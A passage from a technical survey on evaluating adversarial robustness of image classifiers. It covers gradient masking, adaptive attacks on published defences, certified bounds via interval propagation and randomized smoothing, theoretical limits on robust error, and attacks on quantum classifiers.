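Masking often leaves signs in the results. FGSM may outperform PGD, black-box attacks may outperform white-box ones, or random sampling may find errors that gradient-based attacks miss. The error rate may also fail the two checks described earlier, by not rising with ε or never reaching its maximum. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that nothing was masked, although some masked models show none of them. Athalye and colleagues had themselves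 cautioned that the list might not cover every case.

### Defences that failed a second test

Uesato and colleagues repeated the original kind of test on five defences, then ran an attack chosen to avoid that test's weakness. They used 1,000 images per test, except for PixelDefend, where the computation required limited them to 100.

| Defence and limit | Original kind of attack | Accuracy left | New attack | Accuracy left |
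|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM on the undefended network | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet, 2/255 | PGD on the undefended network | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet, 2/255 | Attack on 21 fixed versions | 36% | Gradients averaged over the randomness | about 1% |
| Guided denoiser, ImageNet, 2/255 | Attack on the undefended network | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
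| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

PixelDefend adjusts each image to make it more probable under a model of natural images, and then classifies the result. Uesato and colleagues' new attack cut its accuracy from 75% to about 10%, so its obscurity to the original attack, meaning the error that attack missed, was at least about 65 points. The new attack may also have missed harmful changes, because PixelDefend takes a lot of computation to run and they could not search for long. Athalye and colleagues used a differentiable substitute for the adjustment step and cut PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Because the two unrelated methods gave such similar results, an error in either one is unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

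The guided denoiser is a neural network that cleans an image before another network classifies it. It won a competition against more than 100 attacks that had no access to it. The original white-box test computed adversarial images on the classifier alone, and these stopped working once the denoiser altered them. The denoiser's gradients were usable, however, and ordinary PGD on the two networks together reduced the accuracy to zero.

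Adversarial training was the only defence that remained effective. The adversarially trained network was more accurate under SPSA than under PGD, and SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. Adding SPSA to PGD would therefore have lowered the measured robust accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence against gradient masking in that network, although another kind of attack could still cause more errors.

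Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. One of these, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had scored 80% accuracy under attack with perturbations limited to 0.031. An attack using a differentiable substitute for the encoding reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved on its own. The network had probably learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training. The two defences that withstood the new attacks were both forms of adversarial training.

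The defences in these two studies may have looked suspicious from the start, so their failure rate can't be assumed to hold for the whole field. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on a broader sample of 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of them and within 0.03 points for the other. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Of nine randomized classifiers, seven dropped by more than 10 points. Drops that large were the majority only among the randomized classifiers, although *Auto-ART* (2026) states that most of the models lost more than 10 points. Several research groups did not supply their models, so even this sample may make the field look more robust than it is.

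### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence being tested. Athalye and colleagues require the attacker to design it after the defence is final and to use everything the threat model allows the attacker to know. Almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. They selected thirteen defences published at three leading conferences, nearly all with adaptive tests, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

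One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All. Small changes to an image switch different parts of this network on and off, so its loss consists of many short plateaus with jumps between them. The gradient at a point describes only the plateau that point is on. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around each image and followed that average for 100 steps. The adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack dropped from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

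Another defence added random noise to each image and flagged the image as adversarial if the class scores changed more than usual. This works well against ordinary attacks, because PGD produces images on which the classifier is unusually confident, and attacks that seek the smallest change stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an unmodified image from another class. The classifier misclassified every altered image, and the detector caught 17% of them in one setting and 10% in another, compared with the 71.4% its developers had claimed. When the attack also averaged over the added noise, the detector caught none.

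Repeating an adaptive attack from an earlier paper is not enough, because that attack was adapted to the earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests how far language models can automate the work by asking them to write attacks on published defences. Each attack must return 1,000 altered images, and its score is the defence's accuracy on them. Returning the images unchanged gives a score of 85.8%.

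### Comparing attacks at equal cost

A new attack can appear stronger just because it runs longer. *Evaluating the Evaluators* presents AttackBench, which gives every attack the same budget of forward and backward passes and keeps the best result found within it. The benchmark covers 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each network, it combines the best results of all the attacks into one curve of accuracy against ε. An attack's optimality score depends on how close its curve comes to this combined curve, and is 100% when the two coincide.

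Auto-PGD was one of four attacks that did consistently well, but its score on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the implementation. The version in the AdvLib software library scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* attributes such gaps to details like the choice of loss and the number of restarts. An attack's name is therefore not enough to identify what a tester ran. Even an attack with a perfect score could still miss harmful changes, because the best curve comes from the same 102 attacks and would omit any change that all of them missed.

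Equal budgets are useful for ranking attacks, but a tester measuring a classifier's robustness should keep searching until more computation finds no new errors. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

Counting steps is also an imperfect way to measure how much computation an attack uses. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) finds that successive steps of a gradient attack repeat much of the same computation. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), which tests classifiers of networks of linked items, separates the time to train a substitute model from the time to run the attack. In its tests, the fastest gradient-based attack differed between datasets.

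*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains popular. It still finds many errors that PGD misses. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network kept 51.31% accuracy at 8/255 under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. One 50-step run takes about 100 passes through the network, while AutoAttack can take thousands, so the two attacks were not compared at equal compute. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found two training set-ups that improved robustness under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

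How much AutoAttack underestimates the error rate depends on the defence. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the gap is probably small, because attacks that work in different ways succeed on nearly the same images. For defences that disrupt gradients, an adaptive attack can remove almost all the accuracy that AutoAttack leaves. k-Winners-Take-All kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 0.16% under the adaptive attack, though the two teams may have tested different copies of the network. AutoAttack also doesn't try to evade a separate detector. Croce and Hein present the suite as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

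This limitation matters for *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method whose stated effect is to make gradient attacks less successful. It tests the method with PGD and the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack. It also uses Square Attack and images computed on another network with the same architecture, which are useful because neither relies on the defended network's gradient. But images computed on another network often fail to fool the defended one even when harmful changes exist. Tramèr and colleagues note that networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if their training starts from different random values, and that the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time.

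### What a tester should report

Readers can judge how close a measured rate is likely to be to the true error only if they know how hard the tester searched. A report should therefore state:

- the distance measure, ε and the scale of the inputs
- what the attacker knows, including whether the attack covers every part of the defence
- the attack's name, software library and version, and any changes made for this defence
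- the loss, the starting point, the step size, and the number of steps, queries and restarts
- for random classifiers, the number of draws per gradient and the number of wrong answers that count as a success
- the number of test inputs and how the tester chose them
- whether several attacks count together input by input, and whether inputs that were already wrong count as errors
- how much the error rate rises when the tester doubles the number of steps or restarts

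*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives most of these settings in a single table. Its iterative attacks take 50 steps of 0.002, except where the software chooses the step size. They can therefore travel 0.1 in total, enough to cross a region with an ε of 0.02. FGSM had an ε of 0.05 and PGD an ε of 0.02, following the earlier papers that supplied the baselines. If FGSM caused more errors than PGD under these settings, the larger ε could explain it, so the result would not be a reliable sign of gradient masking.

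Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stops improving after a few steps, while a better-tuned attack continues to find errors. A flat curve of error rate against attack steps therefore shows only that this particular attack has stopped finding new errors, and a different loss or step size might still raise the rate.

Publishing the code and the trained network lets other researchers try attacks that the original testers didn't think of. Four of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied in 2018 had complete public code. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they studied, either publicly or on request.

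## Upper and lower limits on the true rate

When an attack stops finding errors, it may still have missed some. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to a given input makes the classifier wrong. If it succeeds, no future attack on that input can work.

### Attacked, worst-case and certified error

After a tester has run both an attack and a verifier, some inputs have a known harmful change, others have a proof of safety, and the rest remain undecided. The attack's error rate counts the undecided inputs as correct, while certified error counts them as errors. On a fixed test set, therefore,

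rate found by an attack ≤ worst-case rate ≤ certified error,

where the worst-case rate is the fraction of these inputs that have at least one harmful permitted change. Sampling error matters only when the tester draws conclusions about new inputs.

The two limits can be close together. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network for certification at an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. AutoAttack caused errors on 63.31% of the test images, and the certified error was 64.16%, which left 0.85% of the images undecided. For an adversarially trained network of the same design, AutoAttack's rate was 58.01%, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each. Results from other attacks on such networks suggest that the true rate is not far above 58%, but nobody has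 proved it.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network with a range that must contain it. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The classifier's score is s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.4, and it outputs 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise. The input (0.6, 0.4) has the correct label 1 and a score of 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4.

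With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Then h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ at most 0.3, so s is at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. Since this is positive, no permitted change makes the network misclassify the input. With more than two classes, the verifier checks that the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

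| ε | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lower bound on s | Actual minimum of s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | certified |
| 0.15 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | safe but not certified |
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 | a harmful change exists |

At ε = 0.15, the bound is negative even though every permitted change is harmless. The bound combines the smallest h₁, which requires a low x₁, with the largest h₂, which requires a high x₁, and no input can have both. This slack tends to grow with each layer of a network. In *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), one quantum classifier's certified accuracy was 39.71 points below its test accuracy, although its accuracy under PGD differed from its test accuracy by only 0.14 points.

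Slower verifiers reduce the slack by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, dividing the range of x₁ into four equal parts and bounding each part separately raises the lowest bound from −0.2 to 0.025, which is enough for a certificate. On a real network, the number of cases can grow exponentially. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) stopped their verifier after 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 did not change which settings performed best, and for one training method it cut the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

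### Current figures

Bounds on ordinary networks are usually too loose to prove anything, so developers train networks specifically for certification. They reduce a loss computed from the interval bounds, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Recent methods combine this loss with the loss on attacked images, which is a lower bound. Melis and colleagues also use the adversarially trained network as a teacher. They train the certified network so that its predictions on attacked images match the teacher's predictions on clean images. Their results, converted to error rates in percent, are as follows.

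| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Certified network, clean | Certified network, AutoAttack | Certified network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.57 | 6.17 | 1.15 | 5.36 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 11.33 | 27.59 | 20.79 | 31.61 | 34.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.45 | 58.01 | 46.31 | 63.31 | 64.16 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 53.22 | 66.84 | 59.94 | 68.86 | 71.81 |

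On MNIST, the certified network's worst-case error rate is at most 6.02% and the teacher's is at least 6.17%. The certified network is therefore provably more robust on this test set, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance in which images were chosen. On the other datasets, the teacher has the lower error rate under attack, but its worst-case rate is unknown.

A network with a higher certified error can still be more robust. In a controlled comparison at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues measured an AutoAttack error of 31.62% and a certified error of 34.80% for their method. CC-DIST, an earlier method that also uses a teacher, had 30.03% and 40.20%. Either network could have the lower worst-case rate, because CC-DIST's certified error may be higher only because its network is harder to verify.

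These certified networks have seven layers. At 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues had an adversarial error rate of 26.3% under AutoAttack, less than half of any certified error in Melis and colleagues' comparison. But the teacher, which also has seven layers, has an adversarial error rate of 58.01%, so most of the difference comes from the small network and its training rather than from requiring a proof. In practice, though, requiring a proof favors small networks, because verifiers of this kind work poorly on large ones.

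Kaulen and colleagues find that certified training has barely improved at larger perturbation limits. At 8/255, plain interval-bound training reaches a certified error of 64.72%, about half a percentage point above the new method. SortNet, a network with a specialised architecture, does better at 59.61%. Researchers also commonly tune their training settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate data instead, the results were always worse. Each certificate is still valid for its own image, but the published figures probably underestimate the certified error on new images.

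### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on the inside of the network, so it also works for large ones. It turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an input, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs f on many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

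R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The formula comes from the worst arrangement of f's answers. Moving the input by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The probability p falls fastest if f gives the original answer on one side of a flat boundary and another answer on the other side, and the input moves straight towards that boundary. The probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d = σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

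The tester cannot compute p exactly and has to estimate it from samples. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies to compute a lower confidence limit on p, which exceeds the true p with probability at most 0.001. If 9,000 copies agree, this limit is about 0.89 and the radius for σ = 0.5 shrinks to about 0.61. If all 10,000 agree, the limit is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ, the largest any input can receive without more samples.

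The table gives certified error in percent for CIFAR-10 at three noise levels. Sun and colleagues obtained these results with an existing system that uses a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before classifying.

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.4 | 43.0 | 64.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 50.5 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 88.8 |
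| 1.0 | 52.0 | 67.8 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 89.7 |

The 100% entries come from a limit on the radius the method can certify. With σ = 0.25, that limit is 0.80, so the method cannot certify any image at 1.0, even if the classifier does not fail on every image. More noise raises this limit but also hides more of the image, which increases the error at small radii.

Sun and colleagues therefore used a second smoothed network to set the noise level for each image. The certificate is valid as long as that level is constant within the radius, and the failure probabilities of the two certificates add up. At radius 0.5, the certified error was 54.7%, compared with 60.9% for an earlier method with variable noise and 50.5% for a fixed σ of 0.5. The fixed σ also had a lower error at radii 0.75 and 1.25. Variable noise is better at radii beyond 1.6, where σ = 0.5 can certify nothing. On ImageNet, the existing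 system with σ = 0.5 had a certified error of 35.6% at radius 0.5.

Unlike certificates from interval bounds, each of these certificates may be false with a probability of up to 0.001, so false certificates could lower the certified error by up to 0.1 percentage points on average. The certificates also apply only to g. The base classifier f may still fail under tiny changes, and a tester has to attack g to get an attacked rate comparable with the certified error. Running g is also slow, since certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a fixed noise level took about 14 seconds on a single graphics card.

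At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the lowest certified error in the table is 43.0%, while one of the networks that Scionis and colleagues attacked had an adversarial error rate of 28.9%. The figures are for different classifiers, so the difference does not measure how many errors the attack missed.

An ℓ2 certificate also covers small ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 2/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.43, so the 43.0% certified error at radius 0.5 also holds for an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. Interval-based training achieved 34.92% at the same limit. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and with σ = 1.0 the certified error at radius 1.75 is 92.7%.

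### How low could any classifier go?

Certificates apply to individual classifiers, but other research examines whether the distribution of inputs forces a minimum error on every classifier. Suppose each input has one correct label. The error region E of a classifier is the set of inputs it labels wrongly, and the probability of E is the clean error. The expanded region E_ε contains every input within ε of E. An attacker can reach an error from exactly these inputs, so the probability of E_ε is the error-region risk, which compares the classifier's answer with the correct label of the changed input.

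A perfect classifier has an empty error region and no risk. The question is therefore how low the risk can be at a given clean error α:

minimise P(E_ε) over all regions E with P(E) ≥ α.

A distribution is concentrated if the minimum is close to 1 even for a small ε. Every classifier with this clean error then has a high error-region risk.

Diochnos and colleagues solved the problem for strings of n random bits, with distance measured as the number of flipped bits. The regions that expand least are Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones. In the earlier ten-bit example, one flip expanded an error region from 24.9% to 74.8%. Their theorem guarantees only that a region of that size grows to at least 47.0%.

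For long strings, the number of ones is approximately normal, with a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. A ball with a probability of 1% contains the strings whose number of ones is at least 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Allowing about 1.17√n flips (2.33 × √n/2) raises this threshold to the mean, so the expanded region contains half of all strings. Every other region of the same probability expands at least as fast, so about 1.17√n flips are enough to raise any classifier's risk from 1% to 50%. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips, or 1.2% of the string. The proof for every n gives a higher figure of 1.52√n.

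This theorem does not limit the adversarial error rate. That rate is measured against the original label, so an attack never raises it for a classifier that always answers 0, as in the ten-bit example. Diochnos and colleagues point out that their result does not cover image distributions. Random bits are independent, whereas neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

### Estimating the minimum for images

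Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, so researchers search samples for regions that expand slowly. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues grouped the most densely packed images into clusters and drew a box around each. They treated everything outside the boxes as the error region, because a region far from the dense clusters should take in few images when it expands. They then adjusted the boxes until the region had the required probability, and compared the result with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

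| | Clean error | Error under attack or after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ limit 0.3: trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ limit 0.3: best region found | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255: trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255: best region found | 14.22% | 29.21% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the MNIST network was close to the best possible, but that concentration could not explain the gap on CIFAR-10. Their search covered only some of the possible regions, and a region outside it may expand less. Apart from sampling error, the search can therefore overstate the minimum but not understate it, although they describe their estimates as lower bounds on the risk of existing classifiers.

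Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, later found such regions by searching among those that lie on one side of a flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a clean error of about 5%, the estimate fell from 18.1% with the boxes to 6.3%. For MNIST at 0.3 and a clean error of about 1%, it fell from 7.24% to 1.75%.

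A simplified example shows how an error region with a flat boundary can expand so little under attack. Suppose the average brightness of images is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a classifier is wrong on exactly the darkest 5%. An attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255 can lower the average brightness by at most 0.031. The attacker can therefore push only images just above the threshold into the error region, which raises the error rate from 5% to about 7.6%. Prescott and colleagues looked for directions like this one, along which images vary much more than the attacker can change them. They started from the directions of greatest variation in the data and kept the one whose error region expanded least.

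They also tested both searches on a problem with a known answer. For 784 independent normal values, a clean error of 5% and an ε of one standard deviation, the true minimum adversarial error is 25.95%. Their own search gave 26.37%, while the search using boxes gave 89.75%.

Prescott and colleagues separate three sources of error in such an estimate. The family of regions may not contain the best one, and the search may miss the best region within the family, both of which make the estimate too high. The finite sample can shift it in either direction. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the best box region approaches the true minimum as the number of boxes T and the sample grow together, but their main theorem assumes at least T⁴ samples. For the 40 boxes they used on CIFAR-10, that is 2.56 million samples, while the dataset has 60,000 images. Their clustering method is also not guaranteed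 to find the best set of boxes.

The certified MNIST network of Melis and colleagues has since done better than one of the box estimates. Its clean error is 1.15% and its worst-case rate is at most 6.02%, below the 7.24% estimated for the same clean error. Like the original comparison, this one assumes that no change within 0.3 alters the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues' relabelling experiment makes that assumption doubtful for MNIST.

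The estimates are more useful as evidence against a barrier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 5% clean error, the minimum risk is at least 5%, because the expanded region includes the original one, and at most about 6.3%, up to sampling error. Concentration therefore does not explain why the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with a clean error of 6.3%, has an adversarial error rate of 26.3%. However, the low estimate does not show that anyone can train a better classifier, because the classifier in this argument is right everywhere outside the chosen region, and a learning algorithm may be unable to find it.

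### Limits from overlapping classes

Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) derived a limit from how close together the classes are, which error regions do not measure. They used optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Their limit uses the original labels, so it applies directly to the adversarial error rate.

If two test inputs from different classes are at most 2ε apart, every classifier has an adversarial error on at least one of them, because it can give their midpoint only one label. If M is the largest number of such pairs that share no inputs, every classifier has at least M errors. When there are only two classes and any function from inputs to labels is allowed, some classifier has exactly M.

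In the example of ten points on a line with ε = 0.1, the input at 0.05 pairs with −0.08, and −0.2 pairs with −0.25. No third pair is possible, so the lowest achievable rate is 2/10. The classifier with its boundary at −0.14 reaches this rate, while the one with its boundary at 0 has a rate of 3/10.

Optimal transport expresses the same count as a cost. Moving an input of one class onto an input of the other costs nothing if they are at most 2ε apart, and 1 otherwise. If the classes are equally common and C is the lowest possible average cost,

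minimum adversarial error = (1 − C)/2.

In the example, two of the five inputs move for free, so C is 3/5 and the minimum is again 2/10.

Unlike the estimates from error regions, this lower limit is guaranteed for a given test set, but it tends to be too low for the distribution behind the test set. At ε = 0, none of the ten points coincide, so the minimum error on the sample is zero. But in the underlying distribution, each input has a 10% chance of the opposite label, so no classifier can have an error below 10%. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that Bhagoji and colleagues did not work out how the sample's limit relates to the true one.

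Prescott and colleagues report that the lower limit on the true rate is close to zero for ℓ∞ attacks on images. This fits Risse and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, where no two images with different labels were within 2ε of each other at the usual ε, so the lower limit for those images is zero.

With more than two classes, counting pairs that share no inputs still gives a valid lower limit on the number of errors, but that limit may no longer be the exact minimum. Suppose three inputs from three different classes are all within 2ε of each other. They can form only one such pair, so the count gives a lower limit of one error. But the classifier can be safe on at most one of the three inputs, so it has at least two errors.

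For classifiers that answer at random, the exact minimum also depends on whether a single point lies within ε of all three inputs. If one does, the probabilities of the three labels at that point add up to 1, so the average error is at least 2/3. If no point is that close to all three, but each pair of inputs has a point within ε of both, the classifier can choose between the pair's two labels with equal probability at that point, which lowers the average error to 1/2.

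## Adversarial error for quantum classifiers

A quantum classifier holds its input as a quantum state, so an attacker can change either the original numbers or the state that represents them. The formula of Li and colleagues covers both attacks. When the attacker changes the state, x is a quantum state and the double bars stand for a distance between states, instead of the distance between lists of numbers used so far.

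### From an image to a quantum state

A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer. Its state is a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the amplitudes a and b may be complex numbers and |a|² + |b|² = 1. A measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and it destroys the combination. The state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits.

Amplitude encoding turns an image into a quantum state by dividing every pixel value by the image's ℓ2 length and using the results as amplitudes. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, which is enough for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and the other 240 are set to zero. The division removes overall brightness, so an image and a copy at half the brightness give the same state.

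Angle encoding uses one qubit per pixel. A brightness u between 0 and 1 becomes the state cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩. These states are easy to prepare, but an MNIST digit needs 784 qubits.

The classifier then applies a circuit, which is a sequence of operations called gates. Some gates rotate one qubit by an adjustable angle, and others link two qubits. Training adjusts the angles, much as it adjusts the parameters of an ordinary network. Li and colleagues simulated circuits with ten qubits and 200 layers. Each layer had three angles per qubit, which made 6,000 angles in total. Each qubit stood for one class, and its output was the probability of measuring 0 minus the probability of measuring 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The label was the class whose qubit had the highest output.

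### Two places to attack

An attacker who changes the image before encoding can treat a quantum classifier like any other function from pixels to labels. The usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits still apply, and so do mathematical results that hold for every classifier, as *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2021) points out.

An attacker can change the state itself if it travels over a quantum network. The sender or an interceptor could alter every copy of the state or replace some of the copies. Li and colleagues consider this fairly impractical today, because large organisations run most quantum computers as closed systems. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (Catak, Seo and Cali, 2025) adds the measurement as a possible target, but tampering with the measurement is not an evasion attack, because it changes the classifier instead of the input.

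Most quantum states do not encode any image, so an altered state may have no correct label. Li and colleagues avoid this by allowing only states that encode some real input.

### Trace distance and fidelity

Fidelity measures how much two states overlap. For two pure states, which are states without any random mixing, it is the squared size of their inner product, F = |⟨ψ|φ⟩|². Infidelity is 1 − F, and the trace distance is

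D = √(1 − F).

The states |0⟩ and √0.99|0⟩ + 0.1|1⟩ have inner product √0.99, so their fidelity is 0.99, their infidelity is 0.01 and their trace distance is 0.1. A measurement in the computational basis gives the outcome 1 with probability 0 for the first state and 0.01 for the second. Another measurement distinguishes them better, with an outcome that has probability 0.55 for one state and 0.45 for the other. This difference of 0.1 equals the trace distance, which is the largest difference any measurement can produce in the probability of an outcome.

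A change to the state can therefore have only a limited effect. If a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability above 0.6, no change within a trace distance of 0.1 can alter the label. But if an attacker changes the image, this protection depends on how far that change moves the encoded state.

Under angle encoding, small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the quantum state. The fidelity between two encoded images is the product of cos²(πΔᵢ/2) over all pixels, where Δᵢ is the change in pixel i. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.01 gives a fidelity of 0.82 and a trace distance of 0.42. Changing each by 0.1 makes the two states almost perfectly distinguishable. Keeping the trace distance within 0.1 limits a uniform change to 0.0023 per pixel, less than one step of an 8-bit image.

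Under amplitude encoding, the trace distance is the sine of the angle between the two images, treated as vectors. An MNIST digit has an ℓ2 length of about 9, so a trace distance of 0.1 permits an ℓ2 change of about 0.9. Spread evenly over the pixels, this change is about 0.03 per pixel, 14 times as much as under angle encoding.

Li and colleagues chose trace distance because it is related to detection. A defender who checks copies of the state needs a number of copies roughly proportional to the inverse of the infidelity, which is on the order of 100 copies at a trace distance of 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01.

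Other papers use different scales. Liao and colleagues use the trace norm, which is twice the trace distance, so a limit of 0.1 on their scale corresponds to a trace distance of 0.05. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (Guan and Ying, 2026) uses infidelity. For pure states, an infidelity of 0.1 corresponds to a trace distance of 0.32.

### Labels from a finite number of runs

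A simulation can calculate the probability of every outcome exactly, but a real quantum computer gives only one outcome per run, so the tester estimates the probabilities by repeating the circuit and counting the outcomes. If an outcome has probability p, its observed frequency after S runs has variance p(1 − p)/S. Researchers call this variation shot noise because each run is called a "shot".

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.52. After 100 runs, the standard error is 0.05, and a majority vote picks the wrong class about a third of the time. This error rate falls to about 10% after 1,000 runs and almost to zero after 10,000.

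Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.52 to 0.49. With exact probabilities, the tester counts one new error. With 100 runs, the chance of a wrong label rises only from about 34% to 58%. Using too few runs raises the clean error and hides part of the attack's effect, so a reported rate should include the number of runs used for each label.

Shot noise also increases the number of circuit runs an attack needs. Gradients on quantum hardware are usually computed with the parameter-shift rule, which runs the circuit with one angle increased by a quarter turn, runs it again with the angle decreased by a quarter turn, and takes half the difference between the outputs. Guan and Ying give the number of runs for one gradient as twice the number of input values times the number of runs per setting. For 784 pixels and 1,000 runs per setting, that is about 1.6 million runs,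 and a 50-step PGD attack would need about 78 million. Each entry of the gradient would still have a standard error of up to about 0.02. For entries much smaller than 0.02, the estimated sign, which FGSM relies on, is close to random.

### Six simulated classifiers

Li and colleagues avoided shot noise by simulating the circuits with exact outputs and gradients. They trained three classifiers on MNIST (M1 to M3) and three on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images (F1 to F3). All six used amplitude encoding.

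The three classifiers in each group differed in their softmax temperature t. During training, softmax divides the ten outputs by t and turns them into class probabilities. The outputs lie between −1 and 1, so with t = 1 the correct class cannot get a probability above 45%, and training keeps pushing the outputs apart. With t = 1/20, a difference of 0.2 between two outputs already makes one class 55 times as probable as the other.

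Li and colleagues attacked the images using PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 100/255, or 0.39. They also adapted PGD to attack the state. Each step moves the normalised image along the gradient, then moves it back to a trace distance of 0.1 from the original if it has gone further than that. They used a temperature of 1/50 for the gradients because this came closer to the classifier's final choice of a single label and generally made the attack more effective.

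The table shows error rates in percent. The "estimated minimum" columns give estimates of the lowest rate that any classifier with the same clean error could reach.

| Model | t | Clean error | ℓ2 attack | Estimated minimum, ℓ2 | State attack | Estimated minimum, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 25.4 | 37.6 | 27.3 | 61.7 | 30.7 |
| M2 | 1/10 | 16.0 | 24.3 | 16.8 | 50.1 | 18.6 |
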